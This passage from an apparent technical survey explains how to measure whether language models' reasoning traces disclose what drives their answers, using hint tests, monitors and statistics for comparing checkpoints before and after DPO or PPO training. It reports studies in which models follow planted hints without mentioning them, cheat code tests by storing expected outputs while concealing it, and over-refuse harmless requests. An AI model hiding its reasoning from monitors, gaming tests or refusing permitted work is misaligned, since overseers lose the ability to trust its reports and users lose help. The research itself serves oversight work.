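| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 → 43 |
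| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 → 43 |
| MMLU (mixed exams) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 → 71 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 → 96 |

Accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. On LogiQA, the trace added one point of accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other set except AQuA. A model's ability also affects the results. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. A checkpoint can therefore score worse on truncation simply because it has become good enough to answer without a trace.

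An average over a question set doesn't show which traces are post-hoc. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts the truncation, paraphrase and filler tests to score each trace separately. For example, if the model's answer to Mia's problem settles on £2 after step 2, only the first two-thirds of the trace influenced it.

### Planting a hint

The hint test leaves the trace alone and changes the prompt:

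1. Ask each question normally and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether each of those traces mentions the hint.

Suppose the hint changes the answer on 40 of 100 problems, and the traces for 10 of those 40 mention it. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 problems don't count, because there is no sign the hint affected them. With 40 traces, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%, so a small change after training would be hard to detect.

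A report of disclosure also has to include the number of answers the hint changed. The table compares that model with two hypothetical versions of it after further training.

| Checkpoint | Answers changed by the hint | Traces that mention it | Disclosure | Undisclosed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 10 | 25% | 30 |
| After run A | 80 | 20 | 25% | 60 |
| After run B | 10 | 2 | 20% | 8 |

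Run A left disclosure unchanged but doubled the number of answers whose cause the trace leaves out. Run B lowered disclosure, but the model now rarely follows hints, which most users would prefer.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions and measured how often the traces mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the paper's main figures as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace may still leave it out.

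Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found disclosure rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. The training method and the model family predicted disclosure better than size did. Disclosure also varied with the kind of hint, and the models disclosed 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion. Keyword searches found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young thinks this shows that models suppress the acknowledgment, though final answers are also shorter and leave out much else. Either way, an evaluator who reads only the final answer will underestimate disclosure.

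It is hard to decide whether a trace "mentions" a hint, because a model might bring up the professor cited in the hint only to check its finished answer, or it might say that the professor's view determined its answer. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the disclosure rates they measured spanned 12.9 percentage points. Changing classifiers between checkpoints could therefore hide a training run's effect or create a false one, so the same classifier must be used for every checkpoint.

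### Steps that are honest but unnecessary

A model may work out internally that twelve pens make four packs and also write this down. Deleting the sentence won't change the answer, so a truncation test would classify it as post-hoc. But the sentence is still a true report of what the model did, and it seems unfair to call it unfaithful because deleting it has no effect.

Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, but they see "no strong reason to believe" it is, since the model would have given the same answer without it. A trace that fails the truncation test may still be faithful, but the test gives no grounds for trusting it.

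In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) call a trace *sufficient* if it contains enough information to determine the answer, and *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. An honest but unneeded trace is sufficient but not necessary. They also define *completeness*, which holds when the prompt provides no further information about the answer once the trace is known. An unmentioned hint violates this condition, so their "completeness" is closer to disclosure than to including every step.

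Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a similar objection to the hint test. Any explanation in words has to compress what happened in the network, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They replaced each trace that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the model had been using those traces even though they didn't mention the hint. In the first example, the model might invent a price that leads to the teacher's £9. Its answer would then depend on a trace that conceals the real cause.

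They also sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or visual marks, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance.

The 90% figure could arise even if most traces omit the hint. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone who read a single trace would miss the hint in 87% of cases. The objection is a good reason not to call an omission dishonest. However, disclosure measures what a reader can learn from the trace, and an innocent omission leaves the reader just as uninformed as a dishonest one.

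### What reasoning training does by itself

Reasoning training can also change disclosure, and its effect is the baseline for judging an alignment run. Anthropic's study tracked disclosure during reinforcement learning that rewarded outcomes. According to Young, disclosure improved modestly and then levelled off. Where training taught the model to exploit hints for reward, it used them more and more but mentioned them in its traces less than 2% of the time.

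OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covers more than hints. Its 13 evaluations each give a trace to a second model, the monitor, and they come in three types:

- Intervention evaluations make a controlled change, such as planting a hint, and the monitor looks for evidence of it in the trace.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solution routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
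- Outcome-property evaluations have the monitor predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The process evaluations come closest to checking the reasoning steps themselves, because human experts list the valid routes beforehand.

The main score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, a protection against false alarms that plain disclosure lacks.

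Monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs and then changed little. OpenAI treats these as only two data points and does not rule out a decline at larger scales. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, so checkpoints need to be compared at the same reasoning effort. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This is worrying for alignment training because, as Young notes, sycophancy is widespread in models trained on human preferences.

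Asking a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped the monitor, but mostly when the monitor could read the model's new trace as well as its reply. Follow-up questions are therefore an easy second check on a suspicious trace.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that the gains depend on the training data. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps on different kinds of problems, rewarding only correctness and format. They planted hints in most of their tests and used the same score as OpenAI.

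| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best score from the first 300 steps, so random variation alone would make it somewhat positive. The differences between rows are more informative. Instruction-following data, which rewards a model for meeting the constraints in a prompt, gave the largest early gain. Adding it as a final stage, after training on the other three kinds, raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the smaller model. Better problem-solving did not reliably bring better monitorability, and in some domains the two moved in opposite directions.

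Training the smaller model on easy mathematics problems gave an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved hard problems too rarely to settle into consistent ways of reasoning.

The researchers also found a reason to treat high hint-based scores with caution. Checkpoints with these scores attended more to the prompt, and their answers often attended less to the trace. A model that attends closely to its prompt may be more likely to mention a hint the prompt contains, even if its answer doesn't depend on what it wrote. In a separate test, the researchers edited the conclusion of a trace to see whether the answer changed to match. The results agreed well with the hint-based score on most tasks for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently outside mathematics for the smaller model.

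Training on mathematics alone can reduce disclosure. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with ordinary GRPO and no hints, then planted wrong hints at evaluation. The longer the model trained, the less often its traces mentioned the hints it followed. This fits the late loss for mathematics in the table. OpenAI may have seen no such decline because large developers use broader training data. An alignment run that includes mathematics could therefore lower disclosure even if its preference rewards did not. Preference rewards that accidentally grade the trace are a separate possible cause.

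### Training for higher faithfulness scores

Several groups have tried to raise faithfulness with DPO or GRPO, but they measure it differently. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems and used two faithfulness scores. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO beat DPO by 0.491 to 0.314 on whether the trace logically implies a reference explanation, and by 0.748 to 0.576 on a model judge's rating of coherence and correctness. Both scores assess how good the reasoning looks without cutting the trace or planting a hint, so they don't show whether the trace discloses what decided the answer.

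In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers follow from its written steps. They used tasks where a fixed rule turns the steps into a decision, such as adding up the points on a marking checklist. They edited the checklist and looked at whether the model's mark changed to match. In the DPO training pairs, the preferred response followed the edit and the rejected one ignored it. A model got credit for a case only if its decision matched the steps both before and after the edit.

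DPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on chemistry marking from 0.52 to 0.73, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.02 on the same task. On fact-checking, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.31 to 0.29, although its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%. A model can use its steps and still fail this test by misapplying the rule. When Somov and colleagues let models pass the edited steps to a tool that applied the rule, most of the mismatch disappeared, so many of the failures were errors of this kind. Some strong code models, though, seemed to bypass the trace and work directly from the program.

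In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined whether gains on one test carry over to others. They sampled several traces for each question and scored them with a single test, such as truncation. They used the highest- and lowest-scoring traces as a DPO pair, and trained a separate version of each model to imitate the highest-scoring traces. They then scored the trained models on the other tests.

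Gains on one test carried over unevenly to the others. Across the truncation, inserted-mistake, filler and paraphrase tests, training on one improved the score on another in 45 of 72 combinations on a school-science set and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Chance alone would give about 36 on each set. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. These two tests conflict because the first rewards a model for changing its answer when the trace changes, and the second rewards it for keeping its answer when only the wording changes.

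Training improved the other scores more reliably when it targeted a test in which the experimenters make the model forget the knowledge behind a step and check whether its answer changes. Those scores rose in 24 of 30 cases on the science set and 23 of 25 on LogiQA, but the gains were small. Across all the tests, DPO raised scores by an average of 0.020 and imitation by 0.013, on scales that mostly run from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on how the evaluator decides what counts as mentioning the hint, so their experiments don't show whether disclosure improved.

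Jia and colleagues measured whether the trace discloses what decided the answer. They kept GRPO's rewards but changed how the model learns from them. In their most successful version, the weights change only through the tokens of the trace, not those of the prompt or the answer. This discourages the model from learning a direct route from prompt to answer.

In one experiment, a small Gemma model did arithmetic with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary GRPO, it learned to follow the hint, but its traces seldom included the hinted number. With the changed update, the number appeared much more often. This is weak evidence, because a trace that actually solves the problem will also contain the number whenever the hint is right. In a more convincing check, the researchers altered the hint in either the prompt or the trace. They found that ordinary GRPO made the answer depend increasingly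 on the prompt, while the changed update kept it at least as dependent on the trace as on the prompt.

Another experiment rewarded Gemma models for repairing code so that it passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a table. Their traces almost never revealed this with ordinary GRPO but often did with the changed update, though the models kept cheating.

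The benefit also carried over to hints the model had not seen in training. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with the changed update, explicit mentions of the wrong hints held steady instead of declining, and accuracy without hints matched that of ordinary GRPO. The model still followed wrong hints about as often, so the training only made their influence easier to see.

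## Comparing a model before and after alignment training

If a model's average completeness score falls after an alignment run, the cause could be the run itself, a new prompt template, a lower token limit or chance. To attribute the fall to the run, an evaluator has to hold everything else constant and know how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

### The procedure

1. Take the checkpoints from just before and just after the alignment stage.
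2. Give both the same prompts, with the same template, temperature (the setting for how random the output is), reasoning setting and token limit. Sample several traces per prompt.
3. Split all the traces into steps in the same way, remove anything that identifies the checkpoint, and shuffle them.
4. Have one judge score the shuffled traces.
5. Match the results by prompt, and report accuracy, refusals, trace length and step quality separately.
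6. Repeat the comparison with a control run on neutral data.

The right "before" checkpoint isn't always the base model. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), includes Think models, which write a reasoning trace, and Instruct models, which answer directly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that imitation training for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model started from the Think model's imitation checkpoint. Comparing Instruct with the base model would therefore mix the effects of two rounds of training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used the Think checkpoint for its comparison and found that the Instruct imitation training made the model's explanations less useful for predicting its behaviour, although post-training as a whole made them more useful.

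A base model is a poor starting point for this comparison because it needs its own prompt. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested Olmo 3 at each training stage in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, and the base model gave a usable answer only about 55% of the time. A special prompt with worked examples raised this above 99%, but any difference between the base model and the next checkpoint could then come from the prompt. The researchers drew no conclusions from the base model's results.

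The prompts should include hard problems, to test whether the model now skips steps it needs, and ordinary requests, to see how the reasoning behind everyday replies changes. They should also include harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, to check for over-refusal.

The hard problems should also be new to the model, because a model that has memorized an answer can skip reasoning steps and still get it right. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem. The model still produced the right answer for 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older benchmark, but for none of those in AIME 2025.

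To reduce the effect of random variation in the model's answers, it is safer to sample more answers at the normal temperature than to lower the temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

Shuffling the traces doesn't make scoring fully blind, since a judge may favour one checkpoint's style without knowing which checkpoint it is. Tu and colleagues recommend scoring the same outputs with several versions of the judge's prompt and reporting the spread in scores. If the spread is as large as the apparent effect of training, the result depends on the judge's prompt.

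### Controls

The simplest control compares a checkpoint with itself. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) had each of 40 model configurations answer the same 180 questions about self-interest twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a change of that size after training would be little evidence of an effect. Results for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to run both checkpoints on the same server.

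Another control is a training run of equal size on neutral data, since any fine-tuning can change a model, whatever the examples teach. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, and trained a control on correct answers to the same questions. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, the control 79% and the model trained on harmful answers 62%. The estimated effect of the harmful answers is therefore a fall of 25 points when measured against the original model, but 16 when measured against the control. The control's 8-point fall was within the noise, so it is uncertain how much of the 25-point fall came from fine-tuning itself.

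The neutral data determines which cause the control can isolate. If the control for safety fine-tuning uses harmless requests with traces from the same source as the safety examples, any remaining difference comes from the safety content. If the control instead uses traces that the model wrote itself, the difference also includes the effect of imitating another writer. For preference training, an evaluator could keep the same response pairs but choose the preferred response in each pair at random.

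Both runs should be repeated with a different random seed if the budget allows. They also need testing at every reasoning setting people will use. One of Kaplan's models was trained on data that was 75% harmful. With reasoning on, its answers about self-interest were indistinguishable from the control's, but with reasoning off, its rate of aligned answers was 30 percentage points lower than the control's. These figures describe only the answers, so they don't show whether any reasoning steps were missing.

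The evaluator should separately count traces that hit the token limit. These traces often stop before their last steps, so a judge will call them incomplete even if the reasoning was sound. If training makes traces longer, more of them will hit the limit, and completeness will seem to fall. The evaluator should score finished traces on their own, then recalculate accuracy with the unfinished ones counted as failures.

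Dhoot and colleagues used both ways of counting to test how much reasoning helps models decode hints. The results mostly agreed, but in one case, counting unfinished traces as failures turned the apparent benefit of reasoning into a 25-point loss. Kaplan let the model retry up to three times when it ran out of tokens. That works for scoring answers, but it would bias a study of trace length towards traces short enough to finish.

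### How many problems are enough

Suppose a checkpoint solves 12 of 30 problems before alignment training and 9 after it. The fall is 10 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{30}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{30}}\approx0.12$$

or about 12 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 14, so the result shows very little.

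Pairing the results by problem removes much of the noise because mostly the same problems are hard for both checkpoints. Suppose both solve 8 problems, only the earlier checkpoint solves 4, and only the later one solves 1. The standard error falls to about 7 points. That still isn't enough to rule out chance, because only five problems changed. If each was equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would happen three times in eight. Even if the model had lost three problems and gained none, a split that one-sided would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

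Repeated sampling reduces the noise further. With *K* attempts per problem from each checkpoint, Miller's formula for the paired standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma^2_{\text{before}}/K+\sigma^2_{\text{after}}/K}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of problems, and ω² measures how much the true change in success rate differs from problem to problem. The two σ² terms measure how much the result varies between attempts at the same problem. More attempts per problem shrink the σ² terms but don't change ω². Only adding problems can reduce the effect of ω².

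In the paired example, the three terms add up to about 0.157 for a single attempt. If 0.04 of this is ω², the standard error with 16 attempts per problem is about 4 points. If the fall were still 10 points, the interval would run from about −18 to −2, which is reasonable evidence of a real loss. The last column of the table gives the number of problems needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 5 points at the 5% significance level.

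| Design | Standard error with 30 problems | Problems needed for a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 12 points | about 1,400 |
| Paired, one attempt | 7 points | about 490 |
| Paired, 16 attempts | 4 points | about 150 |

The gains are similar on real benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together cut the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

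Averaging many attempts can make a small test look more precise than it is. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and Ai2 averages 32 attempts at each. The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between repeated runs. But every run used the same 30 problems, so this figure leaves out the uncertainty from having so few problems. In the worked example, that uncertainty alone is nearly 4 points.

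Comparing step scores requires even more problems. As with the coverage rubric, an evaluator should score only solved problems, and here both checkpoints must have solved them. In the example, only 8 problems qualify, far too few to detect a change in completeness. Steps from the same trace are not independent, and neither are traces for the same problem, so 500 scored steps from 8 problems give only 8 independent observations. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles both pairing and this kind of grouping.

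The problems that both checkpoints solve tend to be easier, and missing steps may do the most harm on problems the model no longer solves. The evaluator should therefore also read the traces for the four problems that only the earlier checkpoint solved. An evaluator who finds no change should report how large a change the test could have missed.

### When refusals shorten the average trace

A fall in average length can have nothing to do with how the model reasons. In this invented case, a model answers 100 prompts before and after safety fine-tuning:

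| Prompts | Before: refusals, average trace | After: refusals, average trace |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hard problems | 0, 1,000 tokens | 0, 1,000 tokens |
| 30 ordinary requests | 0, 400 tokens | 0, 400 tokens |
| 30 harmless requests that look harmful | 0, 600 tokens | 24, 160 tokens |
| All 100 | 0, 700 tokens | 24, 568 tokens |

The average trace is 19% shorter after alignment training because the model now refuses 24 of 30 harmless requests, after about 50 tokens of reasoning each. It still writes 600 tokens for each of the other six. It also solves the same 24 hard problems as before, with every reasoning step intact, so the training caused over-refusal but did not change the model's problem-solving.

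An average step score would be just as misleading. If every trace scored 3.8 out of 4 for coverage before training and the refusals now score 0, the average falls to 2.9 even though no solved problem has lost a step. The evaluator has to count refusals first, then score the steps on prompts that both checkpoints answered.

Refusals and content can also change together. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that Olmo 3's DPO stage increased both the number of supported factual claims and the number of refusals. The opposite problem arises when a model declines to answer less often. On one factual test, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs left 102. On the questions both attempted, the second model was slightly less accurate (10.5% versus 12.5%).

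### Reading accuracy, length and step quality together

Accuracy, length and step quality can each change while the other two stay the same, so an evaluator has to report all three. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to write logical reasoning that a program can check, compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after DPO. The model solved 7,213 problems at least once both before and after DPO, another 8 only before, and another 25 only after. An 8-to-25 split would rarely happen by chance, but the net gain of 17 problems hardly changes the total. Reliability and trace quality improved more consistently, which a count of solved problems would not show.

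In the table, step quality means completeness and relevance on problems that both checkpoints solve. The explanations are starting points for further tests.

| Accuracy | Length | Step quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Shorter | Same | The model repeats itself less, or refuses more |
| Same | Shorter | Worse | The trace omits steps, but the model can still reach the answer without writing them |
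| Lower | Shorter | Worse | The model skips steps it needs |
| Lower | Longer | Same | More traces hit the token limit, or the model gets lost on harder problems |
| Lower | Same | Same | The model refuses some problems, formats answers differently or has forgotten facts |
| Same | Longer | Worse | Irrelevant or repeated material has crept in |
| Higher | Any | Worse | More answers come from memory, a hint or steps the model doesn't write |

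### Open models with a checkpoint after every stage

Outsiders can run this comparison only if the developer publishes the checkpoints, and many don't. *Stick to What You Know* notes that Qwen 3 Instruct has no public checkpoints between imitation training and the final model. Ai2's model families are the main exception, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the exact files for several of them.

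| Family | Public checkpoints | Responses preferred in DPO | Separate trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (7B, 32B) | Base, imitation, DPO, final | A strong model's over a weak model's | Yes |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (7B; 32B as Olmo 3.1) | Imitation, DPO, final | The same, plus a model judge's choices | No |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | Imitation, DPO, final | A model judge's choices | No |
| OLMo 2 (1B to 32B) | Base, imitation, DPO, final | A model judge's choices | No |

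*Coopshift* (2026) adds smaller options, including SmolLM2 and Zephyr, which have checkpoints from before and after DPO. Ai2's newest release, announced in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), also has intermediate checkpoints, but its models are all base models, with no alignment stage to compare.

None of these families is ideal for studying alignment training. Olmo 3 Think writes long traces, but its DPO stage was meant to improve reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues paired responses from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. Better steps after this stage therefore wouldn't be evidence that training on people's preferences improves reasoning. Tülu 3's DPO stage is closer to ordinary preference training, but its models reason inside the reply.

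Olmo 3's checkpoints don't isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning either. The 7-billion-parameter Think model had no separate safety stage, and safety prompts make up about 4% of its imitation data and 6% of its DPO data. General chat prompts make up about a fifth of the data in the final reinforcement-learning stage, and a language model scores the replies, so that stage isn't pure reasoning training. Ai2's published scores don't measure changes in the reasoning steps, because its evaluation removes the trace before scoring the answer.

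Dhoot and colleagues tested four Olmo 3 Think checkpoints on 100 problems that all four could usually solve. They planted a wrong answer in the prompt's metadata and sampled 20 responses per problem at each stage. After imitation training, the model followed the hint in 19% of responses and concealed the hint's influence in 43% of those traces. After DPO, it followed the hint less often, at 15%, but concealed it more, at 57%. The share of all responses that followed the hint and concealed it therefore barely changed, from roughly 8% before DPO to 9% after. The study tested whether the model disclosed the hint's influence, not whether its traces contained every step.

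Comparing public checkpoints can show that a training stage changed the model, but not which part of the stage caused the change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point about its own results for OLMo 2. For Olmo 3, Ai2 also publishes the training data and code, so outsiders can investigate further by rerunning a stage without its safety examples, or on neutral data of the same size. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that the company Goodfire had used these materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes.

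## Preference training for helpfulness

In the chat models of 2024, preference training usually made answers longer. Those models reasoned inside the reply, so a longer answer could contain more reasoning steps or just more words. For newer models with a separate reasoning trace, some developers report that preference training improves hard reasoning, while others report that it reduces performance. Almost all of this evidence consists of measurements of answer accuracy or length, or a judge's opinion of the answer. None of the training comparisons below scored the completeness or relevance of the steps.

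### Why answers grow longer

Length bias starts in the data. Longer answers tend to contain more detail, which is easy to notice. The usual explanation, described in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024), is that the responses raters prefer tend to be longer than the ones they reject, so the reward model learns to favour length. The language model can then raise its score by writing more, without necessarily improving the answer. DPO has no reward model, but it learns from the same length-biased pairs.

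Lu and colleagues argue that DPO also has a length bias of its own. Its loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and

$$\Delta=\beta\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x)}-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l^t\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, with $T_w$ tokens, and $y_l$ is the rejected one, with $T_l$ tokens. Each term compares the probability that the model in training gives a token with the probability that the frozen copy gives it. DPO sums these terms instead of averaging them, so a longer response has more influence on Δ.

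Suppose every token in both responses has a log ratio of 0.05, and β is 0.1. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, the sums are 15 and 10, and Δ is 0.5. If the lengths are swapped, Δ is −0.5, even though the log ratio per token is unchanged.

It is less clear how this makes a model write more. One argument is that a longer preferred response adds more terms to the update. At the start of training, every log ratio is zero, so all pairs have the same weight and nothing offsets the extra terms. This is a better argument than Lu and colleagues' claim that pairs with an inflated Δ contribute more to the update, because their gradient formula multiplies each pair by σ(−Δ), which falls as Δ rises. In the example, the pair with the long preferred response gets a weight of 0.38 and the other pair gets 0.62.

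*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a different explanation for why DPO makes responses longer. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long responses are less probable, and the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less probable response. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the model's weights affect the loss through log-probabilities, and the loss is equally sensitive to the log-probabilities of both responses. The paper also argues, more convincingly, that when the longer response is the rejected one, DPO makes it less probable but doesn't necessarily make a short response more probable. Training on pairs with a long preferred response therefore lengthens responses, and training on the opposite pairs doesn't reliably shorten them.

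Liu and colleagues trained six models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs, and measured the average reply on two chat benchmarks.

| Starting model | MT-Bench, tokens before → after | AlpacaEval 2, tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, imitation only | 170 → 191 (+12%) | 220 → 266 (+21%) |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 326 → 368 (+13%) | 452 → 487 (+8%) |
| Llama 3 8B, imitation only | 156 → 178 (+14%) | 167 → 235 (+41%) |
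| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 255 → 323 (+27%) | 326 → 393 (+21%) |
| Qwen2 7B, imitation only | 160 → 181 (+13%) | 173 → 204 (+18%) |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 359 → 321 (−11%) | 373 → 437 (+17%) |

Eleven of the twelve averages rose, by between 8% and 41%.

### Correcting the length bias

Researchers soon proposed variants of DPO that depend less on length. Liu and colleagues compared several, including their own, LD-DPO. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates corrected for length.

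| Method | What it changes | Average tokens | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 326 | 38.3 |
| DPO | | 393 | 40.2 |
| SimPO | Averages over tokens and drops the frozen copy | 374 | 39.1 |
| SamPO | Samples equally many tokens from both responses | 368 | 40.8 |
| R-DPO | Adds a term for the difference in length | 318 | 41.1 |
| LD-DPO | Gives less weight to the longer response's extra tokens | 308 | 44.0 |

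In the earlier example, SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, would take 200 tokens from each response, and Δ would be 0 whichever response was longer. LD-DPO gives full weight to tokens up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies the log-probability of each later token by a number α between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of α but list only one setting for each other method, so the comparison may favor LD-DPO.

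When training uses a separate reward model, a larger one can help. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used them to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model. With the smallest reward model, the language model earned higher rewards mainly by writing longer outputs. With the largest, output length stayed much more stable, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 3 points higher.

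The smallest reward model also did much worse when the chat benchmark corrected for style, which suggests that it was rewarding presentation. This was hard to predict from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, where the smallest model scored 92.0 and the largest scored 95.2.

The Nvidia team also tried to train its reward models to penalize irrelevant answers. For some training pairs, a strong model answered a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, and the team labelled this answer as worse than a weaker model's answer to the real prompt. A reward model that scored only fluency would rank these pairs incorrectly. This method directly targets the answer's relevance to the question, but not whether each reasoning step is relevant to the problem.

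### PPO compared with DPO

Classic preference training often uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from responses the language model writes during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead learns from a fixed set of responses, often written by other models.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared the two methods on Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, using the same preference data for both. The PPO models were "far more likely" than the DPO models to reason step by step when given reasoning or mathematics problems, even without worked examples in the prompt. This finding doesn't show whether the steps were complete or relevant.

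Ivison and colleagues suggest that the extra step-by-step reasoning may explain why PPO also led to higher reasoning scores. The table shows the average score on GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard. The model averaged 47.8 before preference training.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 50.2 | 49.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 |
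| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 |

PPO's average advantage was 1.3 points, but it fell to 0.3 without the Nectar dataset. The choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm. In a wider test of DPO on 14 datasets, reasoning scores ranged from 46.0 to 50.9.

PPO and DPO may differ in their effect on step-by-step reasoning because PPO can reinforce worked solutions the model already writes, while DPO trains it on stored responses that may go straight to the answer. Ivison and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did test a larger reward model. When they replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, both trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K after PPO rose from 53% to 58%, while the average over all their benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. As in Nvidia's experiment, the larger reward model improved mathematical accuracy,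 though the training prompts were mostly general.

### More steps or more padding

A model could lengthen its answer to Mia's problem by explaining that twelve divided by three is four, which might fill a gap for a young reader, or by advising Mia to count her change. Counting tokens doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of addition.

Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of the length added by DPO was padding. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, LD-DPO gave replies 85 tokens shorter than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, with a higher win rate. That win rate penalizes length, but LD-DPO also scored slightly higher (7.74 out of 10, against 7.61) on MT-Bench, which has no length penalty.

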